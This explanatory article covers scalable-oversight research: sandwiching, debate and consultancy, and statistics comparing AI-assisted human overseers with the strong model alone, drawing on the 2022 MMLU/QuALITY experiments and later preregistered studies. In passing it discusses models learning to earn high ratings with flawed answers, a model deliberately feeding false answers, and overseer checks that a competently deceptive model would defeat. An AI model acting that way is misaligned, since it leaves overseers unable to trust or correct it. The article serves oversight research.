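# Comparing assisted overseers with the strong model acting alone

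## What it means for an assisted overseer to beat the model alone

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise an AI that is better than they are at a task. Developers train AI assistants partly by having people rate the model's answers and pushing the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares the case where they can't to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to get high marks with answers they know are flawed.

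In many of the proposed remedies, the strong model explains, criticises or argues, and a person (the overseer) uses that help to give the final verdict. The rules for how the model's output reaches the overseer are called a protocol, and the simplest protocol is an ordinary chat. Testing whether a protocol works requires comparing the assisted overseer with something else. The obvious choice is the same overseer without help. A more demanding choice is the strong model answering alone. If accepting the model's own answers gives more correct answers than the protocol does, the protocol has not improved the answers.

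### Sandwiching

Testing oversight of a superhuman AI is difficult because nobody could score the test. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a present-day model is better than some people and worse than others, so its ability is sandwiched between the two groups. The weaker group then tries to get expert-quality work out of the model.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave the idea its first test and spelled out the three parties:

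- The non-experts understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some skill or knowledge that they would need to do it reliably or to check the model's work.
- The model has most of the skill or knowledge, but does not reliably put it to use when someone simply asks.
- The experts can do the task and judge the results. They stay out until the end, and the non-experts may not use anything the experts have said or written.

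Cotra's running example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one doctor, along with a great deal of outdated and mistaken material. People with no medical training would try to get only sound advice from the model, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature, and doctors would grade the results afterwards. Cotra also suggested having people who cannot program work with a coding model, and people who know only one of two languages work with a translation model.

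A sandwiching study is informative because it bans expert input. Its non-experts represent everyone in a future where no expert can check the AI, and a method that needs an expert's hints along the way would be useless there. In practice, many experiments replace the experts with questions whose answers are already known, as Bowman and colleagues did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the fuller design. Users without software expertise steer a model that writes software requirements documents, and the paper measures success by how close they come to what expert supervision achieves.

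Cotra's standard was for non-experts to match the expert. In a true sandwich, the expert outperforms the model, so beating the model alone is a lower standard, and a protocol that fails to meet it also fails to meet Cotra's.

### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AIs argue, usually for opposite answers to the same question, and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AIs on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to expose a lie.

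In consultancy, a judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed it as a baseline for debate and as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model might learn to sound right whether or not it is. In a later variant, open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. However, an ordinary chatbot does not argue for the wrong answer on half of all questions.

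### Three accuracies

The comparison uses three scores on questions with known answers. H is the share that the overseer gets right unaided, M is the share that the strong model gets right when its answer is taken as final, and T is the share that the overseer gets right with the model's help. All three should come from the same questions or from samples of equal difficulty, because otherwise a difference in difficulty can be mistaken for a difference in skill.

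If T is higher than H, the help is useful. Debate research has produced such results from the start. Irving and colleagues had two agents argue about a handwritten digit before a weak classifier that saw only six of the image's pixels, and the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges scored 41.3% on their prior beliefs and 57.6% after a debate. But a reader can't tell from H and T alone how many of the questions the debaters would have got right if asked directly.

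T can also easily exceed H when the model is much stronger than the overseer. An overseer who accepts everything the model says scores M, so if M is higher than H, T will be too, even though the overseer has exercised no judgment.

T above M is harder to get, and it shows that the overseer adds something to the model. The overseer might add knowledge the model lacks or a check against a source. The overseer might also add only a better phrasing of the question, which matters for how researchers measure M.

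Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use "human augmentation" for a human-AI team that beats the human alone and "human-AI synergy" for one that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. The same researchers' automated follow-up survey, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that teams beat unaided humans by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those comparisons also measured the AI alone, and in these the teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI by 0.35 standard deviations.

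The 171 come from 54 experiments, which may differ in other ways from the rest, so the second average deserves less confidence than the first. Still, teams beat unaided humans by a wide margin when the AI was stronger than the human, but not when the human was stronger, which fits the arithmetic of easy gains.

### What the overseer has to do to beat the model

Sort the questions into those the model alone gets right, a share M, and those it gets wrong, a share 1 − M. Then look at the overseer's final answers in each pile. Among the questions the model gets wrong, the overseer gets some share right: this is the correction rate, c. Among the questions the model gets right, the overseer gets some share wrong: this is the false override rate, f. The overseer's total is what survives of the first pile plus what the overseer rescues from the second:

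T = M(1 − f) + (1 − M)c

Multiplying out gives

T = M + (1 − M)c − Mf

The overseer therefore beats the model only if (1 − M)c is greater than Mf, which means c must be more than M/(1 − M) times f.

When the model's accuracy M is 75%, it gets 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong. An overseer who spoils one in ten of the right answers (f = 10%) loses 7.5 questions, and so has to correct more than 7.5 of the 25 wrong ones, a correction rate above 30%. At this accuracy, the correction rate must be more than three times f. When M is 95%, the same overseer loses 9.5 questions, so even correcting all 5 errors would not be enough. The correction rate must now be more than nineteen times f, so the overseer can beat the model only if f is below about 5%.

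| Model alone (M) | c must be more than | No correction rate is enough once f reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times f | 67% |
| 75% | 3 times f | 33% |
| 90% | 9 times f | 11% |
| 95% | 19 times f | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 times f | 1.0% |

Beating the model alone gets harder as models improve, even if the overseer's ability to tell right from wrong doesn't change. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of several ways to help human judges, concludes that providing meaningful help is "not trivial" when the assisted judge has to outperform an already accurate model.

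The formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any protocol, but c and f are easy to misread. On a question with four options, an overseer can reject the model's wrong answer and pick another wrong one, which does not count towards c. An overseer can also "override" an answer without having seen it, because both rates refer to the answer the model gives when asked alone, and the judge in a debate may never learn what that was.

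Studies of AI advice usually use the terms over-reliance and under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is similar to a low c and under-reliance to a high f, but studies differ in which cases they count. For example, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, whereas c and f cover every question.

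How often people follow the AI is a much poorer guide. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, consider an AI that is right on two thirds of yes-or-no decisions and people who follow it two thirds of the time. The team scores 100% if people reject only the AI's wrong advice, but 33.3% if they reject only its correct advice.

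Assisted overseers can beat the model alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on people who used an AI to review court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. The assisted reviewers generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the AI on its own. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations and followed most of its correct ones.

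### Deference

Deference is the policy of always accepting the answer that the model gives when asked freely. An overseer who defers never corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one, so c and f are both zero and T equals M, whatever M is.

Always deferring to the model is worthless as a way of supervising it, because the overseer would pass on every false answer if the model started giving them on purpose. But deference is hard to object to as a benchmark, since it takes no effort and anyone can do it. A protocol with T below M uses the overseer's time, and often several runs of the model, to get fewer right answers than deference would have given.

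T can be far above H and still be below M. Suppose the unaided overseer gets 50 of 100 questions right (H) and the model alone gets 90 (M). With help, the overseer corrects 2 of the model's 10 errors but changes 12 of its 90 right answers to wrong ones, and so scores 80 (T). A paper that compares T with H can truthfully report a gain of 30 points, even though the overseer would have scored 10 points higher by always deferring to the model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats a score between the human's and the AI's as a sign that the person relies on the AI too little. This matches the formula, in which T can fall below M only if the overseer has changed some right answers to wrong ones.

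When the assisted overseer's total T equals the model's score M, the overseer may be deferring to the model or exercising judgment. If M is 75%, an overseer who always defers scores 75%, and so does one who catches 60% of the model's errors (c) but spoils 20% of its right answers (f). Telling these two overseers apart requires counting c and f question by question.

Deferring to the model also differs from agreeing with whatever the AI argues inside a protocol. In a consultancy, a judge who always sides with the consultant scores 50%, because the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. In a debate, the two AIs contradict each other, so there is no single answer to accept. The judge's score in either protocol can therefore look good compared with 50% even when the model would have answered nearly every question correctly if asked freely.

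### Which "model alone"?

M depends on how the model is tested. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Bowman and colleagues' model scored 57.2% with a plain prompt and 61.9% when the prompt included five solved examples. It reached 65.6% when it also wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model chose the best attempt. On QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories, it scored 59.2% with the plain prompt and 66.9% with the 20 attempts. An overseer with a T of 63% on MMLU would have beaten the model under the first two conditions and lost to it under the third. The assisted participants in that study beat all of these figures. The solved examples also give the model correct labels from experts, which are not allowed in a strict sandwiching experiment.

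The prompt affects both how far T exceeds M and what that gap means. Bowman and colleagues observed that their participants seemed to have found simple questioning strategies that led the model to argue for the right answer more often than it had chosen that answer unprompted. To that extent, the overseer contributes a prompting technique, and writing it into the model's prompt would raise M to T.

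Access to information can change M more than any prompt can. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the debaters could read the story in question and the judge could not. Beating a model that has the story is very different from beating one that doesn't, and only the model with the story corresponds to asking the debater directly. Even a model that isn't given the story may know it, because the stories are in the public domain and Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4, their AI debater, had probably seen them in training. A figure for the model alone means little unless the researchers state the prompt, the number of attempts the model had and what it was allowed to read.

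## The 2022 MMLU and QuALITY experiments

Bowman and colleagues stated all of these conditions and measured the unaided overseer, the model alone and the assisted overseer on both tests. The assisted participants' advantage over the model is weaker evidence about oversight than it seems, because some of that advantage may have come from what the participants already knew.

### Set-up

The model was a chat assistant that Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful. It had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it.

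The two tests are difficult for people for different reasons. MMLU questions come largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams, so most people lack the knowledge to answer them. A QuALITY question is about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any educated English speaker could answer the question after reading the story carefully, but the participants had only five minutes. The model received the whole story at the start of the chat, and participants could scroll through and search the text.

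Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each test. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. The interface did not pass the question to the model, so participants had to decide what to ask and how much of the question to reveal. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's memory but left it on the participant's screen. After choosing one of four answers, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale and then saw the correct answer.

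The QuALITY instructions warned participants that the assistant would get "less than three quarters right" if they just asked it for the answer. The researchers hoped participants would get 80 or 90% right.

### Results

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided participants, individual average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unaided participants, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
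| Model alone, five solved examples | 61.9% | not tested |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Assisted participants, individual average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Assisted participants, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The averages and votes cover four of the five people on each test, for reasons given below. QuALITY has no score with solved examples because the model could not fit several stories in its input at once. The expert figures come from earlier work. The MMLU figure is the test creators' guess at what a committee of experts would score, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

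The model's help raised the average participant's accuracy by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. All eight assisted participants scored above 71%, so none scored below the model alone. The protocol did not meet Cotra's standard of matching the experts on either test. The average assisted participant scored about 15 points below the experts on MMLU and 17 below on QuALITY.

Participants in a sandwiching experiment should also know when to trust their answers, and the results on this were weaker. The participants' combined confidence reached the top of the scale on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions. Their vote was right on 81% of these, so they were wrong on about 16 questions they had treated as certain. On QuALITY, their combined confidence reached the top of the scale on 89 questions, and their vote was right on 88% of them.

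### How the margin depends on the baseline

On MMLU, the average assisted participant beat the model by 18.2 points when the model had a plain prompt, by 13.5 when the prompt included five solved examples, and by 9.8 when the baseline was the best of 20 attempts. On QuALITY, the margin fell from 17.6 points to 9.9. Nearly half of the apparent advantage on each test therefore disappears when the model gets a better prompt and more attempts, with no person involved.

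The choice of baseline also changes the share of the model's errors that participants must have corrected. If they changed 10% of the model's right answers on MMLU to wrong ones, then to reach 75.4% accuracy they would have had to correct 56% of the errors the model made with the plain prompt, but only 48% of those it made with 20 attempts. The paper does not report correction rates or false override rates, so these figures are only one possibility consistent with the overall accuracy.

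The plain prompt is a reasonable baseline for an overseer whose only alternative is to paste in the question and accept the reply. The 20 attempts are a better baseline for testing whether a person adds something that software couldn't, though other automated methods can score higher. In a later experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*, researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a transcript of a participant questioning it and told it to imitate that person's strategy on new questions. They repeated this for each of their 192 participants. The most successful imitation scored 84.9% on 72 questions, compared with 75% when the model was asked directly. Picking the best of 192 inflates the result, and the researchers thought the long dialogue had mostly given the model more steps in which to correct itself. But the gain is as large as the margin that Bowman and colleagues' participants had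 over 20 attempts, and it required no human judgment on the new questions.

Prompts still matter for newer models. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand online discussions, compares the answers models give directly with those they give after writing out their reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 60.0% to 66.7% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 51.3% to 61.2%. GPT-5 gained only 2.4 points, and the smaller GPT-OSS-120B lost 2.1. Researchers who want a fair score for the model alone have to try several prompts, because no single prompt is best for every model.

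### Other problems with the comparison

The most impressive result in the table, 86.0% on QuALITY, comes from a vote by four people who had each talked to the model separately. The vote multiplies the probabilities that the participants gave each option and picks the option with the highest product, so confident people count for more. Comparing this score with a single model's mixes the benefit of oversight with the benefit of pooling opinions, so the individual averages make the fairer comparison. On MMLU, four unaided people scored 66.0% by voting, slightly more than the model's best result of 65.6%, so pooling alone was enough to catch up with the model. The model's 20 attempts are also a kind of pooling, but a scoring model picks one chain of reasoning from them, and the paper reports no vote among the model's answers.

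The effect of voting may also reflect how people used the model. On MMLU, voting added 8.8 points to the unaided average but only 2.6 to the assisted one. On QuALITY, it added 1.4 points without help and 9.2 with it. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Four people who rely on the same model for facts will tend to repeat the same errors, which would explain the small assisted gain on MMLU. The gain may be larger on QuALITY because people searching a story with the model's help can each find different evidence. These explanations are tentative because each condition had only 100 questions.

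Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for scoring too well without help. The excluded MMLU participant scored 84% and the excluded QuALITY participant 89%, both above the model's best result. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Keeping them would have undermined the sandwiching design, which requires participants who do worse than the model on their own. Excluding them lowers the unaided averages, which would otherwise have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, and so makes the model's help look more useful. It probably doesn't inflate the assisted participants' margin over the model, because people who beat the model unaided would most likely have beaten it with help too. The set-up was still fragile, since one in five recruits outperformed the model without help.

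The three accuracies also come from different sets of questions. Participants answered one random sample of 100 with help and another without, while the model answered the full set from which both samples came, so chance differences in difficulty could account for part of any gap. The standard error of an average of 75% on 100 questions is about 4 points if the four participants tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, and about 2 if their successes were unrelated. The margin of almost 10 points over the best model result is more than twice the larger figure, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true margin could easily be 5 points or 15.

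Showing participants the correct answer after each question is a more serious departure from real oversight, where nobody could do so. Bowman and colleagues did it so that people could find out which strategies worked. They doubted that participants learned reusable facts from the answers, because the questions were so varied, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. But that comparison could miss anything people learned early on. For example, a dozen answers may be enough to learn that the assistant is good at history and bad at arithmetic.

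### What the gain implies about the model

Bowman and colleagues took the assisted overseers' margin over the model as evidence that the model's own answers had not drawn on all of its knowledge. They call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few solved examples or some extra training, would make it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it performs poorly when simply asked to do the task, which does not imply any intention to deceive.

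The paper's own prompts gave weak evidence of misalignment, since adding five solved examples raised the model's MMLU score by less than 5 points. The participants' scores seemed to be better evidence, because people without specialist knowledge reached 75% by talking to a model that scored 57% when asked directly. The model therefore seems to have contained the missing knowledge already. The paper calls this "prima facie evidence of some degree of misalignment".

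The participants' notes partly support this reading. People on the MMLU task learned to trust the assistant's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Several asked for definitions before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer would not sway them. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, looking for contradictions. In one of the paper's randomly chosen transcripts, about a restriction in a property deed, the participant asked what each of the four legal terms meant and which would cover a limit on lot sizes, then reset the conversation and pasted in the scenario and the four options. Both approaches gave the same correct answer.

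Another of the random transcripts shows much less scrutiny. The participant asked two open questions about the sociologist Max Weber, then pasted in the four options and chose the one the assistant recommended. That answer was also correct, but choosing it this way is hard to distinguish from deference.

Cross-examining the assistant by resetting the conversation can expose inconsistent answers, but it can miss a mistake that the assistant repeats, as a third transcript shows. The question was which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The assistant denied in one conversation that it was the hands-off style and in another that it was the authoritarian style, and both times it favoured a democratic or participative leader. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

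The argument that the knowledge must have come from the model also depends on the participants having known little themselves. Their unaided score on MMLU was 57.2%, the same as the model's score with the plain prompt and more than double the 25% expected from guessing. Participants and a model with the same score can know quite different things, in which case a team could outscore both without drawing hidden knowledge out of the model.

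### Longer conversations and lower accuracy

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, tested this possibility on the original transcripts, which Bowman had shared. On MMLU, participants who questioned the model more did worse, the opposite of what one might expect if careful questioning had produced the gains. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to answer correctly.

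Recchia and colleagues report that accuracy was highest when participants sent the model no messages. Bowman's team also repeated the experiment with a stronger model, and the same pattern was steeper in those transcripts. Participants sent an average of 3.6 messages before correct answers and 5.8 before wrong ones, and the odds of a correct answer fell by 15% with each message.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would let a person and a model together beat either one alone, without the person having to judge whether the model was right.

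The message counts fit this rule but do not prove it. Hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so longer conversations would be less accurate even if every message helped. Each participant answered the same 100 questions, so researchers could compare short and long conversations about the same question, but the published tests pool all the answers. Simply deferring to the model should also take only a message or two. Participants averaged more than four, so most were doing more than asking once and accepting the reply, even if the extra effort helped little.

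### An illustrative calculation

A rough sum shows how far the rule could go. It is an illustration and does not measure what the participants did.

Assume that an unaided person either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses at random, and call the share of questions they know k. Their unaided score H is then k plus a quarter of the rest:

H = k + (1 − k)/4

On MMLU, H was 57.2%, which gives k = 42.9%. Now let the same person keep the answers they know and accept the model's answer on everything else. If the model is right on 57.2% of those questions, the assisted score T is

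T = k + (1 − k)M = 42.9% + 57.1% × 57.2% = 75.6%

The observed score was 75.4%. In the earlier notation, f is zero because the person never overrides a right answer, and c is 42.9% because they correct the model's errors on the questions they know. The calculation assumes no skill at evaluating the model's arguments.

For QuALITY, H is 48.6% and M is 59.2%, so the same steps give k = 31.5% and T = 72.0%. Here the participants scored 76.8%, higher than the rule predicts.

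The near-perfect match on MMLU is partly luck, because the result moves by several points when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Know or guess, model answers with plain-prompt accuracy | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| People can rule out one option when they don't know | 72.5% | 68.5% |
| Model is 10 points less accurate on questions people don't know | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| Model answers as well as it did with 20 attempts | 80.4% | 77.3% |
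| Observed | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The first line assumes that people have no partial knowledge. Someone who can rule out one option will guess right a third of the time, so fewer of their correct answers reflect real knowledge, and the rule gains them less. It also assumes that the model's errors are independent of people's ignorance, but questions that are hard for people are probably somewhat harder for the model too. Finally, it assumes that people recognise what they know, but they are sometimes sure of a wrong answer. All three problems lower the result, and skilful questioning could make up the difference.

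The rule predicts higher scores if participants question the model more effectively. If the answers they drew from the model were as accurate as its best of 20 attempts, the rule would give 77.3% on QuALITY, almost exactly what they scored, and would predict a higher score on MMLU than they achieved. The calculation therefore cannot show that MMLU participants merely deferred to the model or that QuALITY participants did more than defer. But MMLU participants could have reached their score without being able to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, which weakens the case for reading the margin as successful oversight.

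The QuALITY result is better evidence that people were checking the model. Participants could not know the answers in advance, because the questions were about a particular story that they had no time to read, so Recchia and colleagues think the rule would not have helped there. They also found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY, in either the original data or the repeat. Participants instead described asking the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer, then searching the story to confirm that the quotation was real. When the assistant paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive word it had used, such as "Jupiter". This method lets even someone who knows nothing about the subject check the model, but it requires a source that the overseer can consult. Later debate experiments often hid the story from the judge, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward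 Stronger Models* (2026) notes that some of the gains from debate in that setup may come from finding evidence.

The distinction matters more as models improve. Under the know-or-defer rule, the gain over the model is (1 − M) × k. With k at 42.9%, the gain is 18 points when the model scores 57.2%, 4 points when it scores 90%, and less than half a point when it scores 99%. These figures assume that the person's knowledge is unrelated to the model's. If the model knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero. Recchia and colleagues used questions that participants could rarely answer unaided in their own experiments, and the assisted participants did not beat the model.

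### The two tests today

Both tests are now too easy for leading models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors, puts current models above 90% on MMLU, the score the test's creators had imagined for a committee of experts. Some of that score comes from familiarity with the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classes 13.8% of MMLU questions as contaminated, meaning they had leaked onto the web, where models could train on them. Rewording the questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 points. But a model that dropped from 90% to 83% would still score higher than the four assisted participants did by voting in 2022.

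*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on QuALITY with access to the story, after removing the questions that models could answer without it, about half of the total. On the remaining questions, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.5% with its extended reasoning switched off, 2 points above the published estimate for people with unlimited time. The weakest model, the small open Qwen2.5-7B, scored 70.4% on this harder selection of questions, which is more than Bowman and colleagues' much larger model scored with 20 attempts.

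A sandwiching experiment needs experts who are clearly better than the model, and experts no longer clearly outperform the best models on MMLU or QuALITY. Researchers could still compare assisted people with the model alone, since the answers are known, but the best models make so few errors on these tests that a study would need many more than 100 questions to detect a realistic improvement.

Small models still score between hurried and careful readers on QuALITY, so a sandwiching experiment with one of them is still possible, but it would be less informative about overseeing the models that most need oversight. Another option is to make the old questions harder. Eltahir and colleagues combine the options for five questions about the same story into a single list of 20, so that a model can no longer succeed by ruling out three weak alternatives. Gemini 3.8 Flash still matched 92.3% of questions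 to the right answer, though it got all five right in only 68% of groups. The paper tests only models, so it is unknown how much better or worse people would do on the combined lists.

New expert-level tests can be used for sandwiching only while models score between non-experts and experts. When researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts who had or were studying for doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that models had passed the experts within about a year. This period may be getting shorter, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to challenge models for years now do so for only months.

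## Two 2025 studies in which people with AI help did not beat the AI

If the 2022 participants did well mainly by keeping the answers they already knew, their advantage should shrink on questions that people cannot answer on their own. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments with such questions. Recchia and colleagues preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. They also chose questions on which the model's direct answers were right exactly 75% of the time, so its score was fixed in advance. People and the model therefore faced the same questions, unlike in 2022.

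| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 55% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 74% |
| People with AI and an extra aid | 73% | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% | 75% |

The "without AI" answers were first guesses in Study 1, but in Study 2 they came after about 20 minutes of web research per question. The extra aid was a pair of opposing arguments in Study 1 and a list of research questions in Study 2.

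### Study 1: free conversation with the model

The 192 participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. The researchers took the legal questions from a bar exam guide and the medical ones from a surgery textbook, keeping only the right answer and one wrong answer for each. In the Lojban questions, participants had to pick the grammatical sentence out of two. The researchers had made the other by shuffling the words of a valid sentence.

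The model was a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Every participant received three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one it had answered wrongly.

Participants recorded their own guess first, then questioned the model freely, typically for about seven minutes per question. They could not search the web. The instructions warned them that the assistant was usually but not always right, and recommended strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had reported. Half of the participants also saw a model-written argument for each of the two answers before they began. Some knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if their questioning strategy worked well when a model imitated it, but knowing this made no measurable difference.

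Participants scored 55% at the start, barely better than guessing, and 71% at the end, but the model alone scored 75%. The four-point shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .007). Recchia and colleagues had predicted that assisted people would beat the model. A paper that compared only the participants' starting and final scores could have presented the conversations as a successful oversight protocol, with a gain of 16 points.

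The group that saw no arguments scored 69%, clearly below the model (p = .003). The group that saw both arguments scored 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from 69% to 77%, so this group may have been slightly worse or slightly better than the model. The paper also reports a smaller rise, from 56% to 69%, based on a fitted statistical model. Those figures appear to describe only the group that saw no arguments, since its final score was 69%.

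### Corrections and overrides

The published counts are enough to estimate how participants lost those four points. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly, a correction rate (c) of 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, so about 545 of the 768 answers were right. Subtracting the 72 corrections leaves about 473 right answers to the 576 questions that the model had got right. Participants answered the other 103 or so incorrectly, a false override rate (f) of about 18%.

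| | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant right | about 473 | 72 | about 545 |
| Participant wrong | about 103 | 120 | about 223 |
| Total | 576 | 192 | 768 |

Corrections added about 9 points to the model's 75% and false overrides took away about 13, which leaves 71%.

Participants could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. They went against the model's direct answer about twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right. But because the model was right 75% of the time, they needed to go against it three times as often when it was wrong as when it was right to match its accuracy. They disagreed with it roughly 175 times and were right in 72 of those cases, or 41%. If they had gone against right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have beaten a model that scored below about 68%.

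The correction rate is also low for questions with two options, where tossing a coin would correct half of the model's errors. Talking to the model therefore probably hurt people's accuracy more than it helped on the questions that the model got wrong.

People caught mistakes less often than the 37.5% figure suggests. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations that ended in a correction. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to believe it. Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one broke the rules by using an outside source, one already knew the answer, and six learned nothing useful from the model. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. Those 40 make up 21% of the questions that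 the model had got wrong.

The model's inconsistency may also have affected the false overrides. If the model sometimes argued in conversation for a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly when asked directly, some participants counted as overriding it were following its advice. The paper sorts only the corrections this way, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives the overseer competently, just as it fails against one that repeats the same mistake.

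### Arguments for both answers

Participants who saw an argument for each side moved less towards the model's direct answer than the other group did. They were also more accurate on questions the model had got wrong (p < .001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on questions it had got right. This comparison was not preregistered, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

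The overall effect of the arguments on accuracy was not significant (p = .43). If both groups had the same false override rate, the four-point difference in their scores implies correction rates of roughly 30% without the arguments and 46% with them. The gap would be larger if the arguments also led people to reject a few more right answers. A 16-point improvement in the correction rate raises total accuracy by only four points when the model errs on a quarter of questions, and by less than one point when it errs on 5%. A study that reports only total accuracy can easily miss an aid that helps people correct the model's errors, which are the cases that matter for oversight.

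The arguments made people's stated probabilities worse. Recchia and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.33 for the group without the arguments and 0.38 for the group with them. The likely reason is that people without the arguments trusted the model more confidently, which improves the score when the model is right three times out of four. Good calibration on average can therefore come from deferring to the model.

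### Study 2: checking the answer on the web

The peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in March 2026, treats Study 1 as preliminary and Study 2 as the main experiment. In Study 2, which addressed several weaknesses of Study 1, participants could consult outside sources, had more time and better pay, and all judged the same written model answer, which could not change in conversation.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK who had completed a small trial version of the task. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-option questions, divided equally among contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban. Experts helped reword or write the questions so that pasting one into a search engine would not bring up the answer. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which reasoned step by step and answered 36 of the 48 correctly.

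For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave final estimates. GPT-4 chose its own answer, so this was a form of open consultancy.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's suggestions included looking up the exact meanings of the word it had translated as "cry" and the alternative it had translated as "scream".

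Participants scored 74% without these guidelines and 73% with them (p = .19). After up to 16 hours of research each, they scored on average about what they would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Scores varied little between people, so the estimate is fairly precise. On these 48 questions, the effect of the guidelines was probably between a loss of three points and a gain of one.

The guidelines lowered scores most among the first 67 participants, where the group with guidelines scored 72% and the group without them scored 74% (p = .027). For the remaining 39, Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the rules about how long to search. The guidelines group then scored 75% and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The changes may have helped, but 39 participants are too few to show it.

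### Ten people without AI

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any output from GPT-4 and scored 73% on average. So in Study 2, unlike Study 1, even a comparison with unaided people would have shown little or no benefit from AI help. These ten could search the web, while the unaided people in Study 1 had only their first guess. An unaided overseer's score depends on the time and sources available, just as the model's score alone depends on its prompt.

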